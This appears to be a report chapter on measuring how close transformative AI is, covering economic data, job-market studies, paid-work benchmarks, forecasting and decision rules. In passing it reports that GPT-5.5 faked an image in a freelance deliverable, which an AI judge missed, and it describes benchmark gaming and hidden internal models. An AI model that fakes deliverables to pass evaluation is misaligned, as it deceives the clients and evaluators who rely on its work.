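*US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reported that the US economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter of 2026, and that investment in computers and related equipment grew at a rate of 37.4%. But Furman, a Harvard economist, used the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy and estimated that GDP would have been only about 0.3% lower without the data-centre boom.

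Most of the difference comes from imports. By the third quarter, spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but Furman assumes companies import three-quarters of what they buy. When an American company buys a server from Taiwan, investment and imports rise by the same amount, so US GDP doesn't change. The server does count towards Taiwan's GDP, so the US figure understates the effect on the world economy.

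The 0.3% is also a total since mid-2024, so it adds less than 0.2 percentage points to growth a year. The total rises to about 0.6% if it includes the extra spending by people who feel richer because share prices have risen.

Furman had earlier estimated a much larger effect. *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1%* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports his calculation that the US economy would barely have grown in the first half of 2025 without investment in data centres and information technology. That calculation only removed the investment from GDP. The newer estimate also removes the related imports and allows for lower interest rates, which would have encouraged other spending such as housebuilding. It is therefore a better estimate of the boom's effect, although Furman warns in *What If?* that the Federal Reserve's model tends to show small responses and handles the financial system poorly.

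Neither number is much evidence about transformative AI, because investment raises GDP whether or not it proves useful. Building a railway, for example, raises GDP before any train runs. Furman's estimate leaves out any productivity gains from using AI, which he thinks are starting to appear but are "debatable and not large".

### What a bubble would look like

In a March 2026 column for the IMF's magazine *F&D*, Marcello Estevão asked whether the world was seeing a short-lived investment bubble or a productivity boom like the one information technology brought in the 1990s. The two look alike at first because share prices, chip orders and construction rise in both.

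A bubble and a lasting boom should start to look different once the data centres open. In a bubble, capacity grows faster than the number of paying customers, so chips sit idle and the price of renting them falls. Companies borrow more to keep building, and more of their sales go to businesses that depend on the same investors. In a lasting boom, revenue catches up with spending, and customers outside the technology industry start to report savings.

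The current evidence is mixed. Memory chips are scarce and revenue is tripling, which doesn't fit with idle capacity. But Brookings finds that companies increasingly finance construction through forms of debt that hide the real risk, and Furman calculates that just seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the US stock market's value since ChatGPT's launch.

If the boom ended and AI shares lost their gains, the Federal Reserve's model predicts that US growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second. The damage could be worse, because the model is weak on finance.

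A crash in share prices wouldn't show that transformative AI was far away. Investors can lose money on a technology that works if they pay too much for it or build too early. A crash would probably delay AI progress, though, because companies would have less money for chips. Afterward, a planner should check whether customers keep paying for AI and whether new models keep improving, since both could continue while share prices fall.

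## Signals from workplaces and the job market

Revenue shows that customers are paying for AI, but not whether AI does work that people used to do. AI affects jobs only through a series of steps: it becomes able to do a task, firms adopt it, they reorganise work around it, they change whom they hire, and eventually wages and total employment change. Each measure below covers one of these steps.

| Link | Measure | How soon outsiders can see it |
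|---|---|---|
| AI can do the task | Tests on paid work | Weeks or months after a model's release |
| Firms adopt it | AI companies' usage data, business surveys | Weeks or months |
| Firms reorganise work | Surveys of tasks, training and workflows | A year or more, and few exist |
| Hiring changes | Payroll records, government wage records | About two months for payroll records, longer for government ones |
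| Wages and total employment move | Official job statistics | Weeks, but only once the effect is large |

The US government's records linking workers to employers arrive four to six months late, according to Equitable Growth's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (2026). Such delays matter less than how long AI's capabilities take to affect what is being measured. Unemployment figures come out every month, but they could look normal for years after AI became able to do people's work.

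### Tests on paid work

The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI can complete whole freelance projects. It has 240 real projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* puts the total at over 6,000 hours of professional work, worth more than $140,000. The median project took a professional about 11.5 hours and was worth $200, according to Scale AI, which built the index with the Center for AI Safety. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's.

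The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out in late 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by mid-2026. Scale Labs now lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.25%, GPT-6 Astra at 20.83% and Fable 5.1 at 17.92%. The index has 240 projects, so those scores mean 51, 50 and 43 successes, and Opus leads Astra by one project. Chance could move any of these scores by about five points, but it can't explain the rise from 6 successes in late 2025 to 51 now.

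Part of the rise came from the testers improving the set-up rather than from better models. Agents can now operate professional design software, work for up to 24 hours and revise their work after a second agent criticises it. The testers allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project. If every attempt had used the full amount, each success would have cost about $950, compared with an average project value of roughly $580. Most attempts probably cost less, but a client who can't tell in advance which projects AI will get right may still prefer to hire a person.

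The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge. The judge ranked the models well but gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from the human evaluators. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, and anyone who opened the 3D model could see that it was crude. An AI judge that isn't good at using design software is likely to miss this. Automated scores could therefore wrongly suggest that transformative AI is near.

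On these projects, AI succeeds about as often on long jobs as on short ones. Current models fail at some work that is quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, and finish in minutes some coding that would take a person hours. METR's time horizons depend on longer tasks being harder for AI, so they are a poor guide to when AI will be able to do this mix of work.

OpenAI's GDPval test covers 1,320 tasks from 44 mainly digital occupations. Each task involves producing something like a document, spreadsheet or presentation. According to Epoch AI, an expert in the field ranks the AI's version against a human professional's without knowing which is which. In 2025 the best models matched or beat the professional in nearly half of the comparisons. In a later update, the top model did so in about 74%.

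The two scores differ so much largely because each GDPval task is a single piece of office work, whereas many freelance projects involve design, sound or video. Neither test covers a whole job. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks are so well defined and self-contained that high scores would not mean AI could automate a digital profession. An accountant, for example, also has to find out what a client needs, chase missing papers and remember what went wrong last year.

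Scores on other tests vary widely. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 75.5% on multi-hour tasks in banking, law and consulting in Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, while the best model scores only 12% on the specialist work in *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026). Any one score therefore depends mostly on which tasks the designers picked, so it is more informative to track how scores change over time on fixed tasks with human judges.

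*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) collected over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of AI's performance on more than 6,000 text-based tasks. It found broad, continuous improvement and little sign of sudden jumps in narrow groups of tasks. If this continues, people in most office occupations should be able to see AI getting better at their work before it becomes good enough to replace much of it.

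### Who uses AI, and for what

Generative AI reached about 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. But this figure includes people who only ask a chatbot for recipes, so it is weak evidence of how many people use AI at work.

AI companies can see directly how people use their models. The Anthropic Economic Index sorts conversations with Claude by the job task they relate to, and separates "automative" use, where someone hands over the task, from "augmentative" use, where AI helps a person do it. A shift towards handing over whole tasks would be an early sign that AI is replacing workers. However, the index covers only one company's customers and relies on Claude to do the sorting. It also reports shares rather than totals, so coding's share of conversations could fall even while people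 used AI for coding more than ever.

Among OpenAI's business customers, weekly requests to its best models per active user rose 3.5-fold between April and November 2026, Newsroom America reports. This may overstate the increase in work done, since an agent can make many requests to complete one task.

Official business surveys cover firms regardless of which AI product they use, but their results depend heavily on how they define adoption. A firm where one person drafts emails with a chatbot could count the same as one that has rebuilt its customer service around AI. That may be why some surveys find widespread adoption while Carollo and colleagues found that most US firms use AI lightly or not at all. Planners would learn more from the share of working hours that involve AI or the number of tasks that firms no longer give to people.

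### How economists measure exposure

Few datasets record which workers use AI, so most employment studies compare occupations by exposure, an estimate of how much of the work AI could affect. The most common measure comes from Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who used GPT-4 to rate each occupation's tasks, as listed by the US government. A task counts fully if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes without lowering quality, half if the model would need extra software to do so, and zero otherwise. An occupation with ten equally important tasks, of which four count fully and two count half, has an exposure of (4 + 2 × ½)/10 = 0.5.

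An occupation's exposure to AI doesn't show whether anyone in it uses AI, or whether AI would replace workers or make them more valuable. Exposed occupations are also mostly office jobs, with more graduates and higher pay than other occupations, so anything else that affects such jobs can look like an effect of AI.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from the payroll company ADP. Its main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. The paper ranks occupations by exposure to AI and splits them into five groups.

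Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Since 0.89/1.10 = 0.81, their employment in the exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups. The gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%.

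Firms created this gap by hiring fewer young people. Exits from exposed jobs, whether through dismissal or resignation, fell at least as much as exits from other jobs. Unemployment benefit claims would therefore be a poor way to detect the change, because graduates who aren't hired haven't lost a job. Base pay has hardly changed.

Among young workers, employment fell most in occupations where people mainly hand tasks over to Claude. Employment growth among them was about 10 percentage points lower in an occupation one standard deviation higher on that measure. Occupations where people mostly use Claude as a helper had no similar decline.

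Tucker's *You’re (not) Hired* (2026) finds a similar pattern in US government records, which cover far more employers. Comparing industries within each state, it finds that employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% in the most exposed fifth of industries over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release. The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but only because firms were hiring into a smaller workforce. If a firm goes from 100 young employees to 80 and from 20 hires a year to 16, its hiring rate is still 20%. It therefore helps to track the number of hires as well as the hiring rate.

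### What else could explain the gap

The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and higher rates discourage hiring. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths stays at about 18 points. But their sensitivity measure, taken from Zens and colleagues, relies on rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects effects on goods-producing industries, so it may miss how the 2022 increases affected office jobs. Tucker attributes up to a quarter of the relative decline to monetary policy.

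Over-hiring of office workers during the pandemic, followed by a correction, can't easily explain all of the fall in young workers' employment in exposed occupations. Relative to the least exposed occupations, their employment rose by about 13 points in the boom that began in 2020, then fell by about 30. The first 13 points of the fall had undone the boom by late 2022, and the other 17 came later. Leaving out technology firms makes little difference.

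Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates cuts the 18-point gap to 9 points. Something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, could be hurting young graduates. The comparison could also be removing part of AI's real effect, because AI is good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks.

The gap is also much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, employment of young workers grew about 13 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth than in the least exposed fifth in the ADP sample. In a large government household survey, the difference was only 2 points and wasn't clearly distinguishable from zero. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) say in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that the discrepancy is concentrated in education, health care and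 public administration, and that part of it comes from revisions to the survey. ADP's clients also tend to be larger firms. The 19% is best read as a figure for ADP's clients, and the national figure is probably lower.

Atkinson and Yamco (2026), in *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, also link AI exposure to falling employment only among younger workers. They conclude that AI has had at most a slight effect on the overall unemployment rate.

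### What happened at firms that adopted AI

If AI is causing the decline, it should be larger at firms that use AI. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, checked this by linking a survey to official records of pay and hours through Statistics Denmark. Their late-2024 survey covered 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 highly exposed occupations, including software developers, office clerks and teachers. They compared changes after ChatGPT's release among workers and workplaces that adopted chatbots with changes among similar non-adopters.

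They found no effect on pay or hours, and ruled out average effects larger than 2% in either direction. Young Danes' employment in exposed occupations did fall, as in the US, but it fell just as much at workplaces that didn't encourage chatbot use.

Work itself had changed more. Where employers encouraged chatbots, provided them and trained staff, 93% of workers had used one at work and 19% said it saved them over an hour a day. Most users spent the saved time on other tasks. About 17% of users at workplaces with some kind of AI initiative had taken on entirely new tasks, such as checking AI's output. Adoption had reached the third link of the chain but not the fourth.

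The Danish records end in December 2024, before AI agents could do much, so they can't rule out an effect since then. But most of the US gap had already opened by 2024, so the Danish result is hard to dismiss as out of date. Tucker's finding that hiring fell immediately after ChatGPT's release also raises doubt that AI caused the gap, because hardly any firm could have reorganised its work that quickly.

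AI could still be responsible through two effects that comparing adopters with non-adopters misses. Firms might have stopped hiring because they expected AI to improve, whether or not they had adopted it, and firms that don't use AI might lose business to firms that do. The most reasonable reading is that the hiring slowdown for young workers is real and that AI probably accounts for some of it by now, but nobody knows how much.

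Freelance work might react sooner, since a client can stop buying without dismissing anyone. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study by Siddiq and Zhang of 2.26 million contracts on the freelance site Upwork, from January 2021 to March 2026. Demand in the categories most exposed to AI fell by about 7%, and clients gave more weight to price and less to a freelancer's education, history and ratings. By contrast, OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* describes research by OpenAI and Upwork that finds larger budgets and more hours for AI-related projects. Both findings can be true if AI reduces demand for some skills and raises it for others, so total freelance earnings are worth watching as well as the shrinking categories.

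### Why diffusion might be slow

The economic historian Paul David studied why electricity took so long to raise productivity in American factories. Many owners first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power around the building. The big gains came later, when each machine had its own motor and owners could arrange machines in the order of the work. This required new buildings and new habits, and owners were reluctant to scrap factories that still worked.

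The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar argument about AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think the speed at which people, organisations and institutions can change limits how quickly AI spreads, especially where mistakes are dangerous. A hospital needs evidence, training and someone to take legal responsibility before it lets AI change prescriptions, and a better model doesn't remove those needs.

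A useful technology can appear to lower productivity at first, while firms slowly reorganise around it. Economists call this the productivity J-curve. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce one unit a year, and it moves ten of them to redesigning its work around AI. Output falls to 90 units, and statisticians record a 10% fall in productivity because they don't count the redesign as output. If the new system later lets the same 100 workers produce 120 units, measured productivity rises by a third from its low point.

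Humlum and Vestergaard think their results fit the early part of a curve in which productivity dips before it rises. But a firm wasting its money on AI would have the same dip, so weak productivity figures can't show whether a boom is coming. Evidence that firms are creating new tasks and retraining staff makes a boom more likely.

### Whether AI could speed its own adoption

Unlike electric motors, AI might do some of the work of redesigning the workplaces that adopt it. An agent that can read a company's manuals, operate its existing software and ask staff how things work might fit into a job with little reorganisation, much as a new employee does. It could also write the software that connects old systems and train the people who use them. Once one copy can do a job, a company can run thousands more as soon as it has enough chips.

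OpenAI's usage data offer slight support. According to Newsroom America, the company found that gains on benchmarks went together with faster growth in use. But this finding concerns customers who had already adopted AI, and they can use a model more often without reorganising their firms. AI also can't grant itself regulatory approval or accept legal liability.

Forecasters can test these views by checking whether the delay between capability and routine use gets shorter as models improve. Suppose AI learns to prepare simple tax returns in 2026 and to audit small companies in 2028, and that it takes eight years for half of accounting firms to hand over the tax returns. If organisations are the bottleneck, handing over the audits should take about as long, but if AI speeds its own adoption, it should take much less time. A fair test would use tasks with similar legal and safety requirements.

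New firms offer a quicker test of whether reorganisation is the bottleneck, because they have no old workflows to replace. If it is, they should pull well ahead of established competitors that use the same models. If AI can adapt to existing workflows, the established firms should keep up. ADP's sample is poorly suited to this test because it contains few firms with under ten employees, and the main results cover only firms that existed throughout the study period.

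The Danish evidence fits slow diffusion well, but it predates the agents that might speed up adoption. Most established firms will probably need years to reorganise even with capable AI, but planners shouldn't count on having the decades that electricity took to spread.

### Which measures could give warning

Tests of AI on paid work come earliest in the chain and are the best candidates for a leading indicator. AI's success rate on the Remote Labor Index's projects has risen from 2.5% to 21% in about a year, a tenfold increase in the odds of success, from about 0.026 to 0.27. Another increase in the odds of the same size would take the success rate to about 74%. This isn't a forecast, because the remaining projects may be harder, but planners might have only a year's notice before AI can do most of the projects.

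Usage data could show whether firms are using a new AI capability. The most useful sign would be a rise in the number of whole tasks that businesses hand over to AI without a person checking each step. Current public data don't measure this well.

A fall in hiring of young workers could be an early sign of wider job losses, because firms can leave a post unfilled more easily than they can dismiss someone. Brynjolfsson and colleagues now update their main results every month. The signal would be much stronger if the gap spread to workers in their thirties, appeared clearly in national surveys and was larger at firms that use AI more. If the gap stays confined to young workers, it may have more to do with causes other than AI.

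Average wages, total employment and unemployment would mostly confirm a change that had already happened. That can be early enough for workforce policy. Sarma and colleagues think it can respond to observed effects such as displaced workers, whereas safety measures have to respond to capabilities. Waiting for observed effects assumes that AI spreads through the economy gradually enough for governments to react.

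### When every workplace signal looks normal

Transformation could begin inside an AI company without affecting any of these measures. Suppose a company builds a model that can do nearly all of its research and keeps it private. The Remote Labor Index wouldn't change, because testers can only use models they have access to. Business surveys and usage data wouldn't change either, because customers would still have the old model. In Mogensen and Stockton's *Beyond benchmarks*, Cotra describes a leading company that releases products only slightly better than its rivals' while its secret models pull far ahead.

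Employment figures wouldn't show it either, because AI companies employ so few people. If Anthropic replaced all 1,334 staff who answered its August survey, US employment would fall by less than a thousandth of one percent. The company might even hire more people to build data centres or sell its products while AI took over its research.

Job statistics could go from normal to alarming very quickly. Cotra expects that by the early 2030s AI will outperform the best human experts at every task that can be done remotely, with physical work following perhaps a year or two later. If so, slow reorganisation at established firms might delay job losses but wouldn't slow the research that made them possible.

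If the job market doesn't give a warning, it would have to come from the AI companies. Cotra suggests that they publish their highest internal benchmark scores on a fixed schedule, such as every three months, even when they have nothing to release. She would also like to know what fraction of changes to a company's code AI both writes and reviews, and how much decision-making authority the company gives it. People can still control what goes into the code when AI writes a large share of it. If AI also does most of the reviewing, people have largely left that part of the work, even if the job market doesn't show it.

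## Combining the signals and deciding when to act

The available signals are imperfect in different ways, and the most informative ones may be visible only inside AI companies. Planners therefore have to combine several weak signals and decide how much evidence they need before acting. Some people doubt that any signal could clearly show that transformative AI is near.

### Whether anything could serve as an alarm

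In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that no event would convince people in general that AGI was close while they still had time to prepare. He cited a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in questionnaires while smoke entered the room. When students were alone, 75% reported the smoke. When each student sat with two people who were secretly working for the experimenters and ignored the smoke, only 10% reported it. Yudkowsky's explanation was that people don't want to look foolish by reacting first. With a fire alarm, everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave.

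He thought AGI would have no equivalent, because people can explain away each new advance and even the inventors of a technology can be surprised by it. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that people wouldn't fly for fifty years, but the brothers flew in 1903.

Katja Grace, who leads the surveys of AI researchers, replied in 2021 that a room filling with smoke is a poor model of a danger that people can discuss for years. Societies have acted on other slow-moving dangers as evidence built up, even though no single event settled the matter.

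Events so far fit Yudkowsky's prediction fairly well. In 2026 an AI model solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics and the head of Nvidia announced that AGI had arrived, yet serious estimates of the date still differ by decades. But a signal that raises the probability of early arrival from 10% to 30% can justify a good deal of preparation, even if most people ignore it. Fire alarms work partly because people install them and agree on what to do before there is a fire. Governments could likewise decide in advance which readings would make them act.

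### Choosing milestones to watch

*Canaries in Technology Mines*, by Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone, proposes a method for choosing what to watch. Experts first list the milestones they think AI must pass to reach some goal, such as high-level machine intelligence. They then draw a map together, with arrows showing which milestones make others possible. The milestones that underpin several others are the "canaries", named after the birds miners used to detect poisonous gas.

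Suppose experts think an automated scientist must be able to write long programs, choose good experiments, work from vague instructions and keep track of a project for months. If they decide that keeping track of a project makes it much easier to choose experiments and work from vague instructions, then keeping track of a project is the canary. Progress on it should come before progress on those two abilities, whereas better programming might not lead to progress on any of the others.

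The map is only as good as the experts' understanding of how the abilities depend on one another, and AI might reach the goal by a route that nobody drew. METR's staff found none of the models' designs for tests of other AI systems useful, though many people would have guessed that a system able to solve a great mathematical problem could also design a useful test. The method is still better than watching whichever benchmark is in the news, because it forces experts to say in advance what a result would imply.

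*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews from August and September 2025 with 25 AI researchers, 11 of them current or former staff of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked what would indicate that AI was about to speed up its own development. Coding ability came up most often, in eight interviews. Five people wanted to see AI do research without help, even if unreliably.

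Several of these milestones are specific enough to compare with the situation in late 2026. One is whether companies keep their best models to themselves. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic said in August that it had no plan to release an internal model that appeared more powerful than Mythos, its best model at the time.

| Milestone | Who suggested it | Position in late 2026 |
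|---|---|---|
| AI has a 40-hour time horizon | Researcher at a leading AI company | Nearly reached, at up to 27 hours |
| AI makes AI researchers ten times as productive | Researcher at a nonprofit | Disputed, with estimates for Anthropic from about 2.5 to 12 |
| AI writes 10,000 lines of code without a mistake | Professor | Unclear, because companies report how much code AI writes and not how much is correct |
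| Companies use their most advanced models only internally | Forecasting researcher | Partly reached |
| AI invents a new way to train models and shows that it works at large scale | PhD student | Not reached in Epoch AI's test |
| AI gets better at judging research ideas, even in unfamiliar fields | Researcher at a large technology company | No direct test, but models are weak at related work |

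The researcher who suggested the 40-hour horizon thought reaching it would take about five more doublings of roughly four months each, which pointed to spring 2027. At the current pace, AI would reach it a month or two into 2027. As with other evidence, AI is closest to the milestone that a computer can check and furthest from those that require judgement. Fifteen of the interviewees distinguished having good ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected having good ideas to be harder for AI. A planner should therefore pay more attention to the last two rows than to the first.

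Some of the other suggestions wouldn't make good signals. One researcher cited results in mathematics and programming competitions, but AI had already reached the top level in those. Another would be alarmed if people couldn't understand at all how a model works, but nobody could fully explain how models worked in 2025.

The interviewees aren't a representative sample. The team invited 182 people and 25 agreed, including ten it had found through personal contacts and recommendations.

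### What makes a signal useful

A good signal should do well on four criteria. It should change early enough for preparations to take effect, and it should rarely appear when transformative AI is still far away. People with an interest in the result shouldn't be able to manipulate it, and outsiders should be able to see it.

Manipulation is a problem for benchmarks. Sarma and colleagues write that OpenAI funded the development of FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its new model's score. The version of Llama 4 that Meta submitted to a public leaderboard had been tuned for conversational style and differed substantially from the version Meta released.

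AI progress may become harder to see from outside the companies. Of the 20 people who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models internal if they can do AI research, and a fifth expected companies to release them. The most common reasons for keeping them internal were that a release would help competitors and that serving customers would use chips the company needs for research.

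The table applies the four criteria to the main kinds of signal. The lead times and false-alarm rates are rough judgements, because nobody can measure them for an event that has never happened. The last column gives the robustness ratings that Sarma and colleagues published in early 2026.

| Signal | Lead time | False alarms | Hard to manipulate? | Visible to outsiders? | RAND rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
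| Growth in compute | Years | Likely | Yes | Chips are, training runs mostly aren't | High |
| Investment in AI | Years | Likely in a bubble | Mostly | Yes | High |
| Forecasts moving earlier | Unknown | Likely | No, forecasters influence one another | Yes | High |
| Benchmarks and time horizons | Months to years | Common, because scores run ahead of real work | No | Only for released models | Not rated |
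| Automation of AI research | Months to a few years | Unknown | No, companies control the figures | Barely | Not rated |
| AI's success on paid projects | Perhaps a year or more before large job losses | Less common | Mostly, with human judges | Only for released models | Not rated |
| Real interest rates | Possibly years | Common | Yes | Yes | Not rated |
| Hiring of young workers | Short | Common | Yes | Yes, after about two months | Not rated |
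| Productivity and total employment | None | Rare once the change is large | Yes | Yes | Low, for forecasts of them |

Sarma and colleagues also gave a medium rating to scaling laws, the regular relationship between a model's performance and the amount of compute and data used to train it. They gave a low rating to predictions of specific years.

Two of the high ratings now look too generous. Compute got a high rating because it follows from the economics of hardware, which outsiders can observe. But in December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that public estimates of the compute behind its models had typically been too high. Growth in AI chip sales has also slowed since 2023 while time horizons have grown faster, so the two signals conflict. Compute is more useful for estimating what companies could afford to build than for judging how close they are to transformative AI.

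The high rating for forecasts is based on a steady shift towards earlier dates, but several well-known forecasters moved their dates later during 2025 and then earlier again in 2026. Forecasts should be rated medium at most, because they reversed direction twice in about a year.

The ratings also leave out most signals that changed in 2026. They cover forecasters' overall judgements and inputs such as compute, but not what AI can do. Sarma and colleagues do call how much AI speeds up AI research the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains in capability. It has the best combination of lead time and relevance in the table but almost the worst visibility, so planners should put more effort into getting access to evidence of this speed-up than into refining signals that are already public.

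### How far one signal should move a forecast

Suppose a planner thinks there is a 20% chance that transformative AI will arrive within three years. A signal then appears that would be seen 60% of the time if arrival were that close and 15% of the time if it weren't. To find the new probability, imagine 100 situations like this one:

- In 20 of them arrival is within three years, and the signal appears in 60% of those, which is 12.
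- In the other 80 it isn't, and the signal appears in 15% of those, which is also 12.

The signal appears in 24 of 100 situations, and arrival is close in half of those 24, so seeing the signal raises the probability that arrival is close from 20% to 50%. If the planner looks for the signal and doesn't find it, the probability falls to 8/76, or about 11%.

The size of the update depends on the ratio of the two percentages, here 60/15 = 4. The false-alarm rate is usually harder to estimate, and it has a large effect. If the signal appeared 30% of the time when arrival wasn't close, the new probability would be only 33%, but if it appeared 5% of the time, it would be 75%. A headline that AI has broken another benchmark record would appear almost every month whether or not arrival was close, so it should barely change the forecast.

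A reading that the planner already expected shouldn't change their estimate much either. If their 20% probability assumes that time horizons will keep doubling every 3.6 months, another doubling on schedule mostly confirms that assumption. A doubling in two months or in eight would be a reason to revise the estimate.

Suppose a second signal appears with the same 60% and 15% rates. If its errors are unrelated to those of the first, it multiplies the odds by four again and raises the probability from 50% to 80%. But if both signals come from the same data, the second will usually appear whenever the first does, whether or not arrival is close. Suppose that once the first has appeared, the second follows 95% of the time if arrival is close and 90% of the time if it isn't. The probability then rises only from 50% to 51%.

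In November 2026, METR published its estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic. Several outlets ran an Associated Press story about it, including Scripps News, under the title *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Ajeya Cotra and the AI Futures Project then based new calculations on METR's figure. Someone following the news could have seen four or five alarming items that all depended on one set of internal company data. The calculations help show what the figure would imply if it is right, but they don't make it more likely to be right.

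It would help more to have evidence that doesn't depend on Anthropic's records, such as payroll data or human judges' scores for freelance projects. Even these sources aren't fully independent, because an improvement in the same few models could affect all of them.

### When preparing is worth the cost

A planner also has to decide how high the probability must be before acting. Weather forecasters use a simple rule for decisions of this kind. If a preparation costs C and would avoid a loss of L, its expected benefit is the probability of the event, p, times L. It is worth doing when

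p × L > C, or p > C/L

If a preparation costs $1 billion and would avoid $20 billion of harm, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%.

The probability should cover the time the preparation takes. Suppose a ministry needs three years to build a new payment system. If the chance of arrival within about three years is 2%, the ministry can wait and ask again next year, but if it is 20%, waiting is too risky. Even if the ministry starts now, transformative AI could arrive after one year, before the system is ready. The rule therefore works best for preparations that are useful even when incomplete.

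The rule often lets people who disagree about dates agree on what to do. With a threshold of 5%, someone who puts the probability at 10% and someone who puts it at 60% should both prepare. Their disagreement matters when preparations are expensive compared with the harm they avoid. If a policy costs half as much as the harm it would avoid, the threshold is 50%, and the ministry should probably wait for stronger evidence.

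The rule makes several assumptions that may be wrong:

- The preparation works. If it would avoid only half of the harm, the threshold doubles to 10%.
- It has no value if transformative AI doesn't come. But a better employment service would also help in an ordinary recession. If those benefits covered 60% of its cost, the threshold would fall to 2%.
- Every dollar of loss matters equally. A government that might not recover from a very large loss should act at a lower probability.
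- The planner must choose now. If a short delay is cheap and would bring much better evidence, waiting can be right even above the threshold.
- Preparing doesn't affect when transformative AI arrives or how much harm it does without the preparation.

Planners can do the most about the fourth assumption, because they can often split a preparation into stages. A ministry could spend 5% of the money on a design and a pilot, which would shorten the lead time for the rest. It could then delay the expensive part with less risk.

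### Planning for a wide range of dates

Applying the rule requires a probability for each lead time, which a single predicted year doesn't provide. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that informed people disagree so much that each of them should spread their probability over a wide range of dates, rather than have a short or a long timeline. He says many already do, including Daniel Kokotajlo, who is known for short timelines. Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI that matches top experts at almost all cognitive work was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then and a 10% chance that it would take more than 25 years.

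Ord's own median is 2038 for AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. He gives roughly a 10% chance that it will arrive within three years and another 10% chance that it will take more than a century. Applying the rule to his figures gives the smallest avoided loss that would make a preparation worth starting now.

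| Lead time | Chance of arrival within that time | Worth starting if the avoided loss is more than |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 10% | 10 times the cost |
| 5 years | 20% | 5 times the cost |
| 12 years | 50% | 2 times the cost |

Preparations that take a long time pass the test most easily, because delaying them creates the largest chance of not being ready in time. Ord's figures seem to predate METR's November assessment, so the probabilities for the next few years may now be too low.

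Ord warns against treating uncertainty as permission to believe whichever date is most convenient. A mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't plan as if it won't erupt, even though it probably won't. Ord also warns against waiting for the uncertainty to go away, which probably won't happen until transformative AI is almost here.

He wants governments to do more to hedge against an early arrival, when they would be least prepared, but he also defends slow projects. A book takes about five years to have much effect. With a one-in-five chance of transformative AI in that time, the book will probably come out early enough to be useful. Plans for later dates should depend less on present circumstances, because by 2035 there may be different leading companies, a different government and much higher unemployment.

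The cost–loss rule helps answer the objection that a very wide range could justify almost any project, because it rejects preparations that cost too much for the harm they would avoid. A planner can also give more weight to forecasters with better evidence, since disagreement among experts doesn't prove that they are all equally likely to be right. But Ord's main point holds for most planners. A government that prepares only for 2030 or only for 2050 is relying on a precision that no forecasting method has shown.

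### Binding triggers and scheduled reviews

A trigger is a stated reading of an indicator that, when reached, starts a review or a policy. A binding trigger starts the policy automatically. In scheduled reviews, officials look at all the evidence at fixed intervals and decide what to do.

Binding triggers answer Yudkowsky's worry, because nobody has to risk looking foolish by being the first to act. They are also fast and make it harder for officials to find a reason to wait. But they depend on somebody choosing the right indicator and number in advance. The people Field and colleagues interviewed were divided on "red lines", limits that should set off a big response from developers or governments. One pointed out that the more precisely someone defines a red line, the less it matches the danger it stands for. Another thought that AI might reach a capability threshold without it mattering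 much. Almost all the interviewees favoured more transparency, such as requiring companies to report how far they have automated their research.

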